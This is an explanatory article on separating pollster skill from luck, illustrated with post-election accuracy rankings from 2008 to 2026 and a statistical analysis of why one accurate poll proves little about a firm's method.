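The firm that comes closest to the result is therefore the one whose house effect, whatever its cause, happens to cancel that year's shared error.

Pasek and colleagues found that in 2024, polls from Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate on average than polls from Democratic or nonpartisan ones. They found no such advantage in a similar analysis of 2022, when the polls did not overestimate Democrats. They suggest that Republican firms may tend to release numbers that are better for Republicans in most elections, which would make them more accurate whenever the average poll is too Democratic.

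A firm that always leans 2.7 points more Republican than the average poll would have had no error in 2024, when the average poll was 2.7 points too Democratic across all offices. In 2022, when the average poll was 0.6 points too Republican, it would have missed by 3.3 points. A firm that always matched the average poll would have missed by 2.7 points in 2024 and 0.6 in 2022. Each firm's average miss over the two elections is 1.65 points, but anyone who looked only at 2024 would have called the first firm outstanding and the second mediocre.

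The table extends the comparison to six elections and adds a firm that leans 2.7 points more Democratic than the average. The shared errors up to 2024 come from Pasek and colleagues. The 3.5-point shared error for 2026 comes from Morris, who calculated it from polling averages instead of single polls. All the misses exclude random error.

| Election | Shared error | Firm with no lean | Firm leaning Republican | Firm leaning Democratic | Closest |
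|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 | Republican lean |
| 2018 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | No lean |
| 2020 | +4.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 7.3 | Republican lean |
| 2022 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | No lean |
| 2024 | +2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.4 | Republican lean |
| 2026 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 | Democratic lean |
| Average miss | | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | |

The Democratic-leaning firm has by far the worst record of the three, yet it would have been the most accurate in 2026. The Republican-leaning firm is the most accurate in three elections out of six, but it is no better on average than the firm with no lean because its bad years cancel out its good ones.

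Chance partly hides the effect of a firm's lean in a single race. Suppose the Republican-leaning firm and the firm with no lean each polled 800 people at random in the same 2024 race. The Republican-leaning firm would come closer to the result about 58 percent of the time. If both firms polled ten races, its average miss would be smaller about 77 percent of the time. A ranking based on many races therefore better shows which firms' leans suited that election, but adding races from the same year doesn't show whether those leans will suit the next one.

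The more accurate method can also change from one election to the next. In 2024, Pasek and colleagues found that firms using voter records or detailed turnout models had somewhat smaller errors than firms that relied on respondents' stated chances of voting. Two years later, the respondents who told Morris they would definitely vote matched the electorate better than the models based on voting history did.

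## How much does one accurate result say about a pollster's method?

AtlasIntel's last national poll of 2026 had Democrats 14.1 points ahead in the vote for the House. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the day after the vote that the firm put the final margin at 13.8 points, which would make its miss 0.3. The polling average had Democrats ahead by only 8.9. AtlasIntel had also done very well in 2024, but these results are weak evidence that it has a better method than its rivals if firms with ordinary methods would often do as well by luck.

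The 0.3-point miss is uncertain because AtlasIntel was projecting the result from an unfinished count. Lakshya Jain of The Argument projected about 13 points, which would make the miss about 1 point. Morris later projected 14, which would make it 0.1.

### Somebody always comes closest

Suppose 20 firms poll the same race and are all equally good. Their errors on the margin follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. We would expect 20 percent of their polls to fall within 1 point of the result and 55 percent within 3. Real polls are similar. Pasek and colleagues found that 22.9 percent of presidential polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign were within 1 point and 57.3 percent were within 3.

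Each of the 20 firms has a 6 percent chance of landing within 0.3 points of the result. The chance that all 20 miss by more than that is 0.94²⁰, or 29 percent, so 71 percent of the time at least one firm will do as well as AtlasIntel did. On average the best of the 20 misses by about 0.24 points and the worst by between 8 and 9, even though their methods are equally good. Thirty-six firms published national presidential polls in the last two weeks of 2024, and the best of 36 equally good firms would miss by about 0.14 points on average.

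Shared error affects which firm wins, since it favors firms that lean the other way, but one firm still has to come closest.

Luck can also repeat. A particular firm has a one in four chance of finishing in the top five of 20, and a one in 64 chance of doing it three elections running. But readers don't pick the firm in advance. They hear about whichever one has the streak, and the chance that at least one of the 20 finishes in the top five three times running is about 29 percent. (Treating the firms as 20 separate one-in-64 chances gives 27 percent. The exact figure is a little higher because exactly five firms must finish in the top five each time.)

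Rothschild noted that 2026 was the second straight election in which AtlasIntel stood out. Streaks like that would turn up regularly even if all 20 pollsters were equally good. At least one would finish in the top five in both elections 81 percent of the time, and in the top two in both about one time in five.

### What a near-exact hit is worth

Pollsters are presumably not all equally good, so an accurate result should be some evidence of a good method. Suppose one firm in five is good, with errors in the lead that have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the rest are ordinary, with a standard deviation of 4. Three points is about the chance error in the lead for a random sample of 1,100 people, so this is a high standard for a good firm.

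In a group of 100 firms, 20 good and 80 ordinary, about 8 percent of the good firms (1.6 firms) and about 6 percent of the ordinary ones (4.8 firms) will come within 0.3 points of the result. So a quarter of the 6.4 firms that come that close are good. A reader who thought a firm had a 20 percent chance of being good should raise that to 25 percent after seeing it come within 0.3 points.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, here in terms of odds:

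odds that the firm is good, after the result = odds before × (probability of that miss for a good firm / probability of that miss for an ordinary firm)

If misses follow bell curves with standard deviations of 3 for a better method and 4 for a worse one, the likelihood ratio peaks at 4/3, when the miss is exactly zero. Even a perfect result would therefore only turn odds of 1 to 4 that a firm has the better method into odds of 1 to 3.

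| Miss on the margin | Chance that the firm is good (20 percent before the result) |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 25% |
| 2 points | 23% |
| 3 points | 21% |
| 5 points | 15% |
| 8 points | 7% |
| 10 points | 3% |

The break-even point is a miss of about 3.4 points. Any smaller miss is mild evidence in the firm's favor.

Each independent result multiplies the odds that a firm is good. Raising the probability from 20 percent to 95 percent means raising the odds from 1:4 to 19:1, a factor of 76, whose natural logarithm is 4.33. If the firm is good, each result adds an average of ln(4/3) + 9/32 − 1/2, or 0.069, to the logarithm of the odds. Reaching 95 percent therefore takes about 4.33/0.069, or 63, independent results.

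These figures depend on the assumed gap between good and ordinary firms. If good firms' errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, 14 results would be enough. But to be that accurate, a firm would need about 2,500 random interviews per poll and no other source of error, unless its weighting removed some of the chance error.

### Many races, one election

A busy pollster might cover 30 races in an election year and pass 63 results in its third election. But races in the same year are not independent tests, because the firm uses the same likely-voter model and weighting approach for all of them. If it misjudges turnout in Ohio, it has probably misjudged it in Iowa too. After three elections it has tested its turnout assumptions three times, however many states it polled.

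Polling errors in the 2026 races were clearly related. If each race's error had been independent and equally likely to favor either party, Democrats would have beaten their polls in 18 or more of 22 Senate races, as they did that year, only about one time in 460. Morris warns that it takes many elections to tell random error from bias.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlation costs. If the errors in n races have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as uncertain as the average of this many independent errors:

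n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, six races are worth 1.7 independent ones. A hundred races are worth just under 2.

### Why the winner usually slips back

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of an extreme result that is partly luck to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 20 firms poll a race, four of them good and 16 ordinary, with the same standard deviations as before, the closest firm misses by about 0.2 points on average. In the next race, that firm misses by 2.99 points on average, while the typical miss for the whole field is 3.03, so it loses almost all of its advantage even though its method hasn't changed. The worst firm improves just as suddenly, from a miss of 8 or 9 points to one of about 3.

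A longer record keeps more of its value. The expected size of a firm's future advantage is:

future advantage = past advantage × S / (S + L/n)

The past advantage is how much smaller the firm's average miss was than everyone else's. S is the variance of the firms' true average misses, which measures real differences in skill. L is the variance that luck adds in one race, and n is the number of independent races. For this mixture of firms, S is about 0.10 and L about 5.3, so a firm can expect to keep 2 percent of an advantage earned in one race, 10 percent after six races, and a little over half after 60. Some aggregators similarly discount short records in their pollster ratings.

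### When a bold call comes true

An accurate poll that was far from all the others may be weaker evidence of the firm's skill than one that agreed with them, even though it is more impressive. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasters' published predictions.

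The same reasoning applies to polls. Suppose careful firms' polls scatter around the industry average with a standard deviation of 3 points, and erratic firms' polls with a standard deviation of 6. Assume there are equal numbers of each, and that one firm's poll matched the election result exactly. If the result also matched the industry average, that firm is twice as likely to be careful as erratic. If the result was 5 points from the average, the firm is 1.4 times as likely to be erratic as careful. At 9 points, about the size of the polls' miss in the 2026 Senate races in Texas and North Carolina, it is 15 times as likely to be erratic. Careful firms rarely publish a poll that far from the average, so they are rarely right when the average is badly wrong.

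Denrell, who teaches at Warwick Business School, argues that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of competence. The school gives the example of a forecaster named Sohn, who won praise despite ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

This argument is weaker for pollsters because it assumes that a firm strays from the average at random. A firm might instead have a better way of estimating turnout, and then its poll would differ from the others exactly when they were wrong. Readers can tell the two apart by checking the firm's polls in races where the average was about right, because an erratic firm will miss those too. AtlasIntel's national poll was 5 points from the average, but the firm also came within 3 points of the result in five of the six Senate races that Stevenson examined for Newsweek, which is some evidence that its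 numbers were not just erratic.

### Newsweek's ranking of five firms

Stevenson compared firms' final polls in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated toss-ups. Five firms met the criteria of a final poll in at least four of those races and a grade of C or better from VoteHub, a site that scores pollsters. Their mean absolute errors were 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena, 2.42 for AtlasIntel, 3.98 for YouGov, 4.88 for InsiderAdvantage and 7.15 for Emerson.

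The top two firms polled all six races, so they can be compared race by race. The error figures are Stevenson's and appear to be calculated from Times/Siena's unrounded margins.

| Race | Democrat's winning margin | Times/Siena's miss | AtlasIntel's miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Iowa | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| Kansas | 5.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | +1.3 |
| Maine | 6.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | +2.6 |
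| Ohio | 5.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | +1.9 |
| Texas | 12.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | | 2.10 | 2.42 | +0.32 |

A positive difference means that Times/Siena was closer, which happened in four races. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.34 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.95 points (2.34/√6), three times the 0.32-point gap. Two equally good firms would finish at least that far apart about three times in four, even if the six races are treated as independent. If the gap were real and stayed the same, an analyst would need more than 400 independent races to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

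First place also depended on which races Cook called toss-ups. Without Maine, AtlasIntel would have come first, by 2.32 points to 2.46. Without Ohio, the two firms would have tied at 2.40. In the four races that InsiderAdvantage polled (Alaska, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio), AtlasIntel missed by an average of 1.35 points and Times/Siena by 1.83.

The choice of score also mattered. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrat in four races and understated the Democrat in two, so its mean signed error was +0.3. Times/Siena's was about −2, because its larger misses all overstated the Republican. Someone looking for a firm without a lean would have picked AtlasIntel, although its average was so close to zero because of a big miss in Texas.

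Some of Times/Siena's success must also have been luck. Its published margins of error averaged 4.4 points. Unbiased polls with margins that size would miss by 3.6 points on average, but Times/Siena missed by 2.10. Weighting may have removed some of the chance error included in those margins, but nobody should expect polls of about 700 people to do this well every time. AtlasIntel, which used larger samples, missed by 2.42 points, close to the 2.3-point average miss expected from flawless random samples of that size.

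The evidence is a little better lower down the table. YouGov and Times/Siena both polled five of the races, and YouGov's average miss was 2.04 points larger, with a standard error of 0.78. A gap that large between equally good firms would turn up about 6 times in 100. But YouGov understated the Democrat in all five races, by 4 points on average, so most of its error in 2026 was a lean against Democrats. According to Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, YouGov's polls that year were about 5 points too favorable to Democrats, so adjusting its 2026 polls for that error would have made them less accurate.

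### Which part of the method helped?

Even if a firm has shown that it is better than its rivals, we still don't know which part of its method made the difference. Fortune (2020) named IBD/TIPP the most accurate pollster of that year's presidential election because its poll had Joe Biden 4 points ahead, which was his lead when the article appeared. Raghavan Mayur, whose firm TechnoMetrica ran the poll, attributed its success to combining several polling methods. That may have helped, but a firm also chooses its weights, its turnout rule and how it treats undecided voters, and one good result reflects all of these choices together.

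It is also hard to learn much about polling methods from the most accurate firms of 2024. Silver Bulletin lists OnMessage first, with an average error of 1.2 points, followed by AtlasIntel and Patriot Polling with 1.5 each. All three consistently had Trump ahead nationally and in all or most of the battleground states. The average poll was too Democratic that year, so results like these would have put a firm near the top whatever the reason for its numbers.

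Comparing many firms should reveal more about their methods than one firm's result does, because the luck of individual firms partly cancels out. Pasek and colleagues tried this for AAPOR with 611 poll results from 86 firms in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. They recorded how each firm found its respondents, interviewed them, weighted them and decided who would vote, then compared average errors.

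| Choice | What went with smaller or larger errors in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Source of respondents | Voter files occasionally did slightly worse than opt-in panels or random addresses. Random dialing was sometimes quite accurate and sometimes far off. |
| Interview method | Polls that included some automated calls had the smallest errors in national and swing-state presidential polling, but the difference was not statistically significant. |
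| Political weights | Weighting on the party people said they supported went with slightly smaller errors. Weighting on registered party sometimes went with larger ones. |
| Demographic weights | Weighting on race and ethnicity or on income sometimes went with smaller errors. |
| Likely-voter model | Voting records and detailed turnout models did somewhat better than respondents' own reports. Giving each person a probability of voting did better than counting people simply as in or out. |

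Pasek and colleagues concluded that no single approach guaranteed accuracy. The likely-voter comparison showed the clearest differences, but it relied on the 39 of the 86 most prolific firms that answered a questionnaire. In 2026, the polling site FiftyPlusOne responded to worries about the decline of live telephone polls by citing the finding that text and live phone polls had similar average errors.

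Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because firms adopt methods in bundles. Firms that used voter files were also more likely to weight on party and to have detailed turnout models. Suppose that weighting on party cuts a poll's average error by half a point and that voter files have no effect on accuracy. If 80 percent of the firms with voter files weight on party and only 30 percent of the others do, the voter-file firms will still look a quarter of a point more accurate. The same problem arises with any practice that careful or well-funded firms prefer.

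Firms that released many polls had smaller errors on average than firms that released one or two. Firms that had polled for campaigns tended to do better than those that had not. Errors were largest among firms that had not polled the 2020 election, and smallest among fairly new firms that had been through an election or two, not among the firms with the longest histories. Pasek and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect which firms survived, since a firm that does badly in its first elections may not be around for the next one.

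Two firms may report the same method but apply it differently, for example by weighting on party to different targets. Many published polls leave out these details.

The polling historian W. Joseph Campbell complained in The Hill that the AAPOR report avoided naming individual pollsters (*Will the 2026 midterms be a 'blue wave'?*, 2026). Naming them would make it easier to hold firms to account for bad polls, but it would not separate the effects of different methods, because each firm's results would still reflect all of its choices combined.

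A cleaner test is to keep the same interviews and change one choice at a time, as Morris did with State Navigate's Wisconsin interviews and Pasek and colleagues did with the 59 samples that pollsters had shared. This shows how a particular weight affects the margin. It takes several elections to show that the weight generally brings polls closer to the result, because the error that polls share changes direction between elections.

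### Large misses and long records

A large miss is much stronger evidence about a pollster than an accurate result. A good firm whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points will miss by more than 10 points about once in 1,200 polls, and an ordinary firm with a standard deviation of 4 points will do so about once in 80. A 10-point miss therefore lowers the chance that a firm is good from 20 percent to 3 percent, while a perfect result raises it only to 25 percent. A firm would need seven or eight exact results to make up for one 10-point miss.

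Pasek and colleagues mention a 2024 New Hampshire poll that was off by 25.6 points. That is more than six standard deviations for an ordinary firm, so sampling luck is not a believable explanation.

Emerson's record in Newsweek's ranking is a less extreme case. If its errors in its four races were independent and had a standard deviation of 4 points, it would average a miss of 7.15 points or more only about 3 times in 1,000. But Stevenson notes that every miss of more than 5 points in his analysis understated the Democrat, so the errors were clearly related. With a correlation of 0.5 between races, the chance rises to about 1 in 40. Emerson was also the worst of five firms, and the chance that the worst of five ordinary firms would do this badly is about 1 in 8 if the firms' errors are unrelated. Emerson's record is still better evidence about its method than the gap between first and second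 place, and the evidence would be stronger if Emerson missed badly again in 2028.

The bell curve also makes large misses look like stronger evidence against a pollster than they are. Real polls produce more very large errors than the curve predicts, because opinion sometimes shifts after the interviews end or a whole group of voters behaves unexpectedly. Either can happen to a good firm. One very large miss should therefore lower a firm's standing less than the table suggests, though still more than one accurate result should raise it.

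Evidence that a firm is good builds slowly over a consistent record. A reader who starts out 20 percent confident that a firm is good should be about 33 percent confident after 10 independent results, 66 percent after 30 and 95 percent after 63, if the firm is good and its results are typical of a good firm. If a fifth of the 20 firms are good, three top-five finishes in a row would raise the reader's confidence to about 36 percent, so the firm would still be more likely to be ordinary than good.

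Silver Bulletin advises readers not to rely much on a firm's performance in a single election and to use ratings based on records going back to 1998 instead. But a firm that has polled since 1998 has probably changed how it finds respondents, how it weights them and perhaps who runs its polls, so its early results provide little evidence about its current method. Silver Bulletin gives recent elections more weight in its ratings, which helps with that problem but leaves fewer results for separating skill from luck.

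## How do news media and pollsters single out the accurate polls after the vote?

Within hours of an election, someone ranks the polls, choosing which ones to include and how to measure their error against a result that is still provisional. A news outlet turns the top of the ranking into a headline, which the firm that came first may quote for years. Each choice made in the ranking can change which firm comes first, even when everyone involved is honest. In November 2026, different choices put different firms first and led to opposite verdicts on the polling industry as a whole.

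### The result keeps moving

American states take weeks to finish counting, so the reported margin keeps changing. The day after the 2026 election, Lakshya Jain of The Argument expected Democrats to win the national House vote by roughly 13 points, and AtlasIntel projected 13.8. Cook Political Report's running count showed a 13.2-point Democratic lead when Verasight used it on November 10. The lead in that count had reached 13.5 points by that evening (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026), 14.1 by November 22 (Political Wire, *A Landslide by Any Measure*, 2026) and 14.2 by December 2 (Political Wire, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*, 2026).

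The table shows how close the same polls came to each of these figures. AtlasIntel's last poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. Two other polls, both using respondents from Verasight's panel, had Democrats ahead by 12 points (Morris's *Strength In Numbers*) and 11 points (The Argument). The polling average, 8.8 points, is the mean of three aggregators' final averages.

| Result used | Democrats' lead | AtlasIntel's miss | *Strength In Numbers* | The Argument | Polling average |
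|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's projection, November 4 | about 13 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| AtlasIntel's projection, November 4 | 13.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Count, November 10 | 13.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Count, November 22 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Count, December 2 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Two polls swap places when the result crosses the midpoint between their leads. For AtlasIntel and *Strength In Numbers* that midpoint is 13.05, so on Jain's projection Morris's poll was a tenth of a point closer, and on every later count AtlasIntel's was. (Morris published whole-number shares, so his true lead could have been up to a point higher or lower than 12.)

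Rothschild reported in Axios that AtlasIntel had placed itself first in a ranking of final House polls, scored against its own projection. That is an obvious conflict of interest, since a firm that believes its poll will tend to believe a projection close to it. But AtlasIntel's projection turned out to be closer to the December count than Jain's, and its poll now looks better than it did in the firm's own ranking, though readers could not have known this on November 4.

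After the 2016 election, Gallup noted that the Democratic candidate's lead in the popular vote was growing as more votes were counted, as it had in 2012. In years like these, a ranking of polls made the morning after the election relies on a count that understates the Democrat's margin, so it favors polls that leaned Republican.

### Fordham University's early rankings

Costas Panagopoulos, a political scientist then at Fordham University, ranked 23 polling organizations by accuracy in the hours after the 2008 presidential election. He estimated that Barack Obama had won by 6.15 points, while the final polls had Obama ahead by an average of 7.52, an error of 1.37 points. He put Rasmussen Reports, Pew, YouGov and Harris Interactive among the most accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pollsters Get Points for Accuracy This Cycle*.

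Obama's final margin was 7.2 points. Pew and Rasmussen had both published a 6-point lead, so their error grew from 0.15 points to 1.2, and any poll that showed a lead of 7 or 8 points was more accurate. A reader sent a correction to The Gospel Coalition, a Christian website that had reposted the ranking, saying that Fordham later issued a complete analysis in which eight other pollsters beat those two. A reader's comment is a weak source for the number eight, but the arithmetic supports the general point that other pollsters did better. The polls as a whole were also more accurate than Panagopoulos first reported, since their average was only 0.3 points from the final margin.

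The same thing happened in 2012, on a larger scale. The day after the vote, Daily Kos' *Most accurate national popular vote pollsters* (2012) included a new Fordham list that scored polls against Obama's provisional lead of 1.7 points. Public Policy Polling (PPP), a Democratic firm, had conducted both of the polls that tied for first place, one of them sponsored by Daily Kos. Talking Points Memo's *Fordham Study* and Outside the Beltway's *Study* both put PPP's win in their headlines.

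Obama ended up winning by 3.9 points. Henning reposted a second version of the list in *Which public poll came closest to the actual 2012 presidential election results?*, and Panagopoulos gave a third in an article with the same title on Fordham's website. The table shows where three of the pollsters placed in each version. They are ranked among all the polls on the list, and tied polls share the higher place.

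| Pollster | Obama's lead in its last poll | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 2 | 1st | 3rd | 9th |
| Pew Research Center | 3 | 13th | 7th | 2nd |
| Democracy Corps | 4 | 23rd | 15th | 1st |

The order of the firms shows roughly which election result each version of the list used. PPP could rank above Pew only if Obama's lead was below 2.5 points, and Democracy Corps could do so only if it was above 3.5. The lists therefore almost certainly differ because the vote count changed. Democracy Corps rose from 23rd to first without changing its estimate, so a reader who saw only the November 7 news stories would have been wrong about which firm was most accurate.

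The bottom of the list changed less. Rasmussen and Gallup, which both had Mitt Romney ahead, tied for 24th place in the first version and for 25th in each of the others. A firm that had the wrong candidate ahead and missed the result by several points stays near the bottom whichever count is used.

The early counts also made it seem that the polls had improved between 2008 and 2012, when they had become less accurate. Measured against the provisional counts, the average poll missed by 1.37 points in 2008 and 0.63 in 2012. Measured against the final counts, it missed by 0.3 points in 2008 and 2.8 in 2012.

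### A great night or a bigger miss than 2016?

Two days after the 2026 vote, The Guardian reported that polling experts were hailing a "great night" for their industry. It named Texas and New Hampshire among only a handful of Senate races in which key polls had failed to gauge the scale of the Democratic victory (quoted in Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail ‘Great Night’*, 2026). The day before, Axios had published an article by Rothschild headlined "Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016".

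Rothschild and the experts in The Guardian were judging the same polls by different standards. The experts considered whether the polls had pointed to the right overall outcome, which they had. Keeter reported that polls had found more than enough chances for Democrats to take the Senate and had indicated that the party would probably take the House. Rothschild considered how far the polls were from the actual margin, and on the national House vote they were further off than the national polls of 2016 had been on the presidential vote.

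The results that Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, published the day after the vote show how far apart the two measures can be. He compared RealClearPolling's final averages with the Associated Press count at 2 p.m. that day. These are six of his races:

| Race | Final polling average | Count on November 4 | Error | Right leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 | 9.5 | yes |
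| Georgia Senate | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 | 9.4 | yes |
| Texas governor | Republican +2.3 | Democrat +7.1 | 9.4 | no |
| North Carolina Senate | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 | 8.6 | yes |
| Georgia governor | Democrat +0.3 | Democrat +8.6 | 8.3 | yes |
| South Carolina Senate | Republican +2.6 | Democrat +4.4 | 7.0 | no |

Polls of the Georgia Senate race and the Texas governor's race were off by about the same amount, but only the Texas polls had the wrong candidate ahead. The Georgia polls underestimated the leader's margin, and an error in that direction can't put the wrong candidate ahead. If they had been off by 9.4 points in the other direction, the Republican, Mike Collins, would have won by 0.8 points.

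In 2016, state polls were on average 3.3 points too favorable to Hillary Clinton, the candidate who was leading, which was enough to hide Trump's win. That moderate error became a famous failure, while some newsrooms treated a larger error on the national vote in 2026 as a success. The 2026 polls got the winner right, which was useful to people who wanted to know which party would run Congress, but it is a weak test of how well pollsters measured opinion.

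Rothschild's comparison with 2016 also depends on which races are counted. The polls missed the national vote by more in 2026 than in 2016, though he acknowledged that a House vote and a presidential vote are only loosely comparable. When Morris included individual Senate, House and governor's races, the average miss was smaller in 2026 than in 2016.

### Which polls get into the ranking

Three weeks after the election, Stevenson published the Senate ranking that put the New York Times and Siena first and AtlasIntel a close second. He used the results NBC News reported on November 24, when the count was nearly complete. This avoided most of the problem that had spoiled Fordham's early lists, so the order now depended on other choices.

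The ranking covered only Cook's six toss-ups. This limited it to contests that many firms had polled, but left out Georgia and North Carolina, two of the three Senate races with the largest misses. On Election Day, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Democrats lead all Senate races surveyed by 'most accurate pollster'* that AtlasIntel had the Democrat ahead by 14.9 points in North Carolina. The Democrat won by 19.6, and including that miss raises AtlasIntel's average error from 2.4 points to 2.7.

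He also left out governors' races, because their candidates and incumbents differ, and House districts, because public polls of them are patchy and campaigns often pay for them. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean the ranking doesn't cover the Texas governor's race, where the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead by more than 9 points.

The minimum of four races excluded any pollster who covered only three, even one who got all three exactly right. A minimum is necessary, because otherwise a firm with one lucky poll would usually win, but it means the "most accurate" pollster here was the most accurate of five.

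AtlasIntel's House ranking and Newsweek's Senate ranking don't contradict each other, because they cover different sets of polls. Times/Siena came third in the House ranking, behind AtlasIntel and Tufts University, and AtlasIntel came second to Times/Siena in the Senate ranking.

### Firms that publish their own scores

Verasight, which sells surveys to companies and academics, announced a week after the election that the two final national polls with its data had "outperformed the polling averages". It explained which polls it included (public national polls whose midpoint fell in the last three weeks) and which vote count it used, so anyone can check the calculation. On the November 10 count, the two polls' average miss was 1.7 points and the polling average's miss was 4.4, "at least double the miss of either poll". On the December 2 count, those figures were 2.7 and 5.4. The polling average's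 miss was still larger, but it was no longer double that of The Argument's poll, one of the two.

The choice of what to compare a poll with matters more. When most polls lean the same way, a poll that leans less can beat the average fairly easily. Verasight's own article mentions a comparison by Morris that scored national likely-voter polls against a 13-point result. Of the 20 other polls, 13 missed by more than 4 points. The remaining seven, like Verasight's, were closer than the polling average.

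Jake Rothschild, Verasight's director of data science, attributed the firm's accuracy to its panel recruitment and up-to-date weighting targets. But The Argument weights its own data, so Verasight's targets can't explain why The Argument's poll was more accurate than the average. Both polls also drew on the same panel, so their accuracy is closer to one success than to two independent ones.

Rasmussen Reports made several choices in its own favor after the 2024 election. Its last national poll had Trump ahead 49 to 46. Rasmussen Reports' *Election 2024* puts the miss at under one point by comparing his unrounded 2.4-point lead in the poll with his 1.6-point lead in the count at the time of writing. The published 3-point lead was off by 1.4 points. Unrounded figures are better for scoring polls, but only if they are used for every firm, and Rasmussen quoted its rivals' results in whole numbers.

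After the national result, the article covers other measures, including how early Rasmussen had Trump ahead and how many winners it named. It reports that the firm got the winner right in 10 of 11 Senate races, but it lists only ten races, which account for all 32 of the Senate polls it mentions. Rasmussen had the loser ahead in Michigan, and its last polls in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were ties, which the firm counted as correct because the results were so close. Its final poll had the winner ahead in the other seven. Rasmussen was accurate in other contests, such as the national House vote, where it had Republicans 3 points ahead and they won by 3. But its Senate score shows how a firm can make its record look better when it grades its own polls.

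Forecasters, who turn polls into probabilities, also do this. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, graded the forecasting site he co-founded against seven other forecasters and the betting markets. In the headline, the site ranks first for the House and second for the Senate, but in the text it ranks second overall on six measures, behind Silver Bulletin.

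For the House, the measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats about a 98 percent chance and scored 0.0003, Silver Bulletin gave them 96 percent and scored 0.0016, and Decision Desk HQ gave them 84 percent and scored 0.026. For a single event that happened, the Brier score ranks forecasters by how much probability they gave it, so a forecast of 100 percent would have come first. Morris conceded that very small differences in modeling could have made any of these outlets look best.

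### From ranking to label

After a firm tops one accuracy ranking, journalists can call it the most accurate pollster in later coverage. In December 2025, Newsweek's *GOP gets midterm warning from most accurate pollster* (Plummer, 2025) reported an AtlasIntel poll that had Democrats 16 points ahead, eleven months before the midterms. The article based the label "most accurate" on Nate Silver's ranking for 2024 and one by the forecasting site 538 for 2020. But a review of 2024 by Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, had put another firm, OnMessage, ahead of AtlasIntel.

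Newsweek used the label for AtlasIntel again on Election Day 2026, this time in quotation marks. Three weeks later, Newsweek's own ranking put Times/Siena first. Someone who read only the headlines would have no reason to connect the two, or to ask which elections, polls and measure the label was based on.

### The poll that "predicted" Trump

The 2016 Daybreak poll kept a reputation for accuracy that it had not earned. The poll, run by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) with the Los Angeles Times, was for months the only major national poll that consistently had Trump ahead. Its final figures were 46.8 percent for Trump and 43.6 percent for Clinton.

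On election night, as Trump won states that most polls had given to Clinton, David Lauter wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *The USC/L.A. Times poll saw what other surveys missed* (2016) that the poll looked like the only major survey to detect the wave of support for Trump. He wrote that it was already clear the poll was at least as accurate as most surveys, which had Clinton ahead by 4 or 5 points.

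That was wrong. By the midpoint rule, the Daybreak poll, which had Trump 3.2 points ahead, could be as close as a poll with Clinton 4 points ahead only if Clinton won the national vote by 0.4 points or less. Compared with a poll that had Clinton 5 points ahead, the limit was 0.9 points. Clinton won by 2.1 points, so the Daybreak poll missed by 5.3 points, while the average national poll missed by 2.1.

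News outlets praised the USC Dornsife/L.A. Times poll for predicting Trump's win, but it was a mistake to judge a poll of the national vote by who won the Electoral College. USC News' *USC Dornsife/L.A. Times ‘outlier’ poll rings true as Donald Trump wins* (2016) and the Los Angeles Times' *The man behind the USC/L.A. Times poll that predicted Trump winning* (2016) both appeared the day after the election. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported that the poll "got it right". The economist Arie Kapteyn, the man in the Los Angeles Times headline, had told a Dutch radio station a few days earlier that Clinton would win.

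In USC Schaeffer's *The Woes of Collecting Public Opinion*, the researchers themselves describe a flood of interview requests from people who wanted to know how they had got it right, and say "we did not actually get it right". When they went back over their data, they found too many rural voters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll 'did a great job. Shocking...'* (2017), they had drawn their panel equally from the country's ZIP codes, and rural ZIP codes have fewer people than urban ones. The usual weights on age, race and gender didn't correct for this, because rural voters were much more favorable to Trump than similar people in cities.

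USC Dornsife reports that the final poll would have had Clinton ahead by one point if it had used the right share of rural voters. The correction moves the margin by about 4.2 points, roughly four fifths of the error. It also removes most of the Trump lead that had made the poll famous, since the reweighted poll had Clinton ahead for most of the fall.

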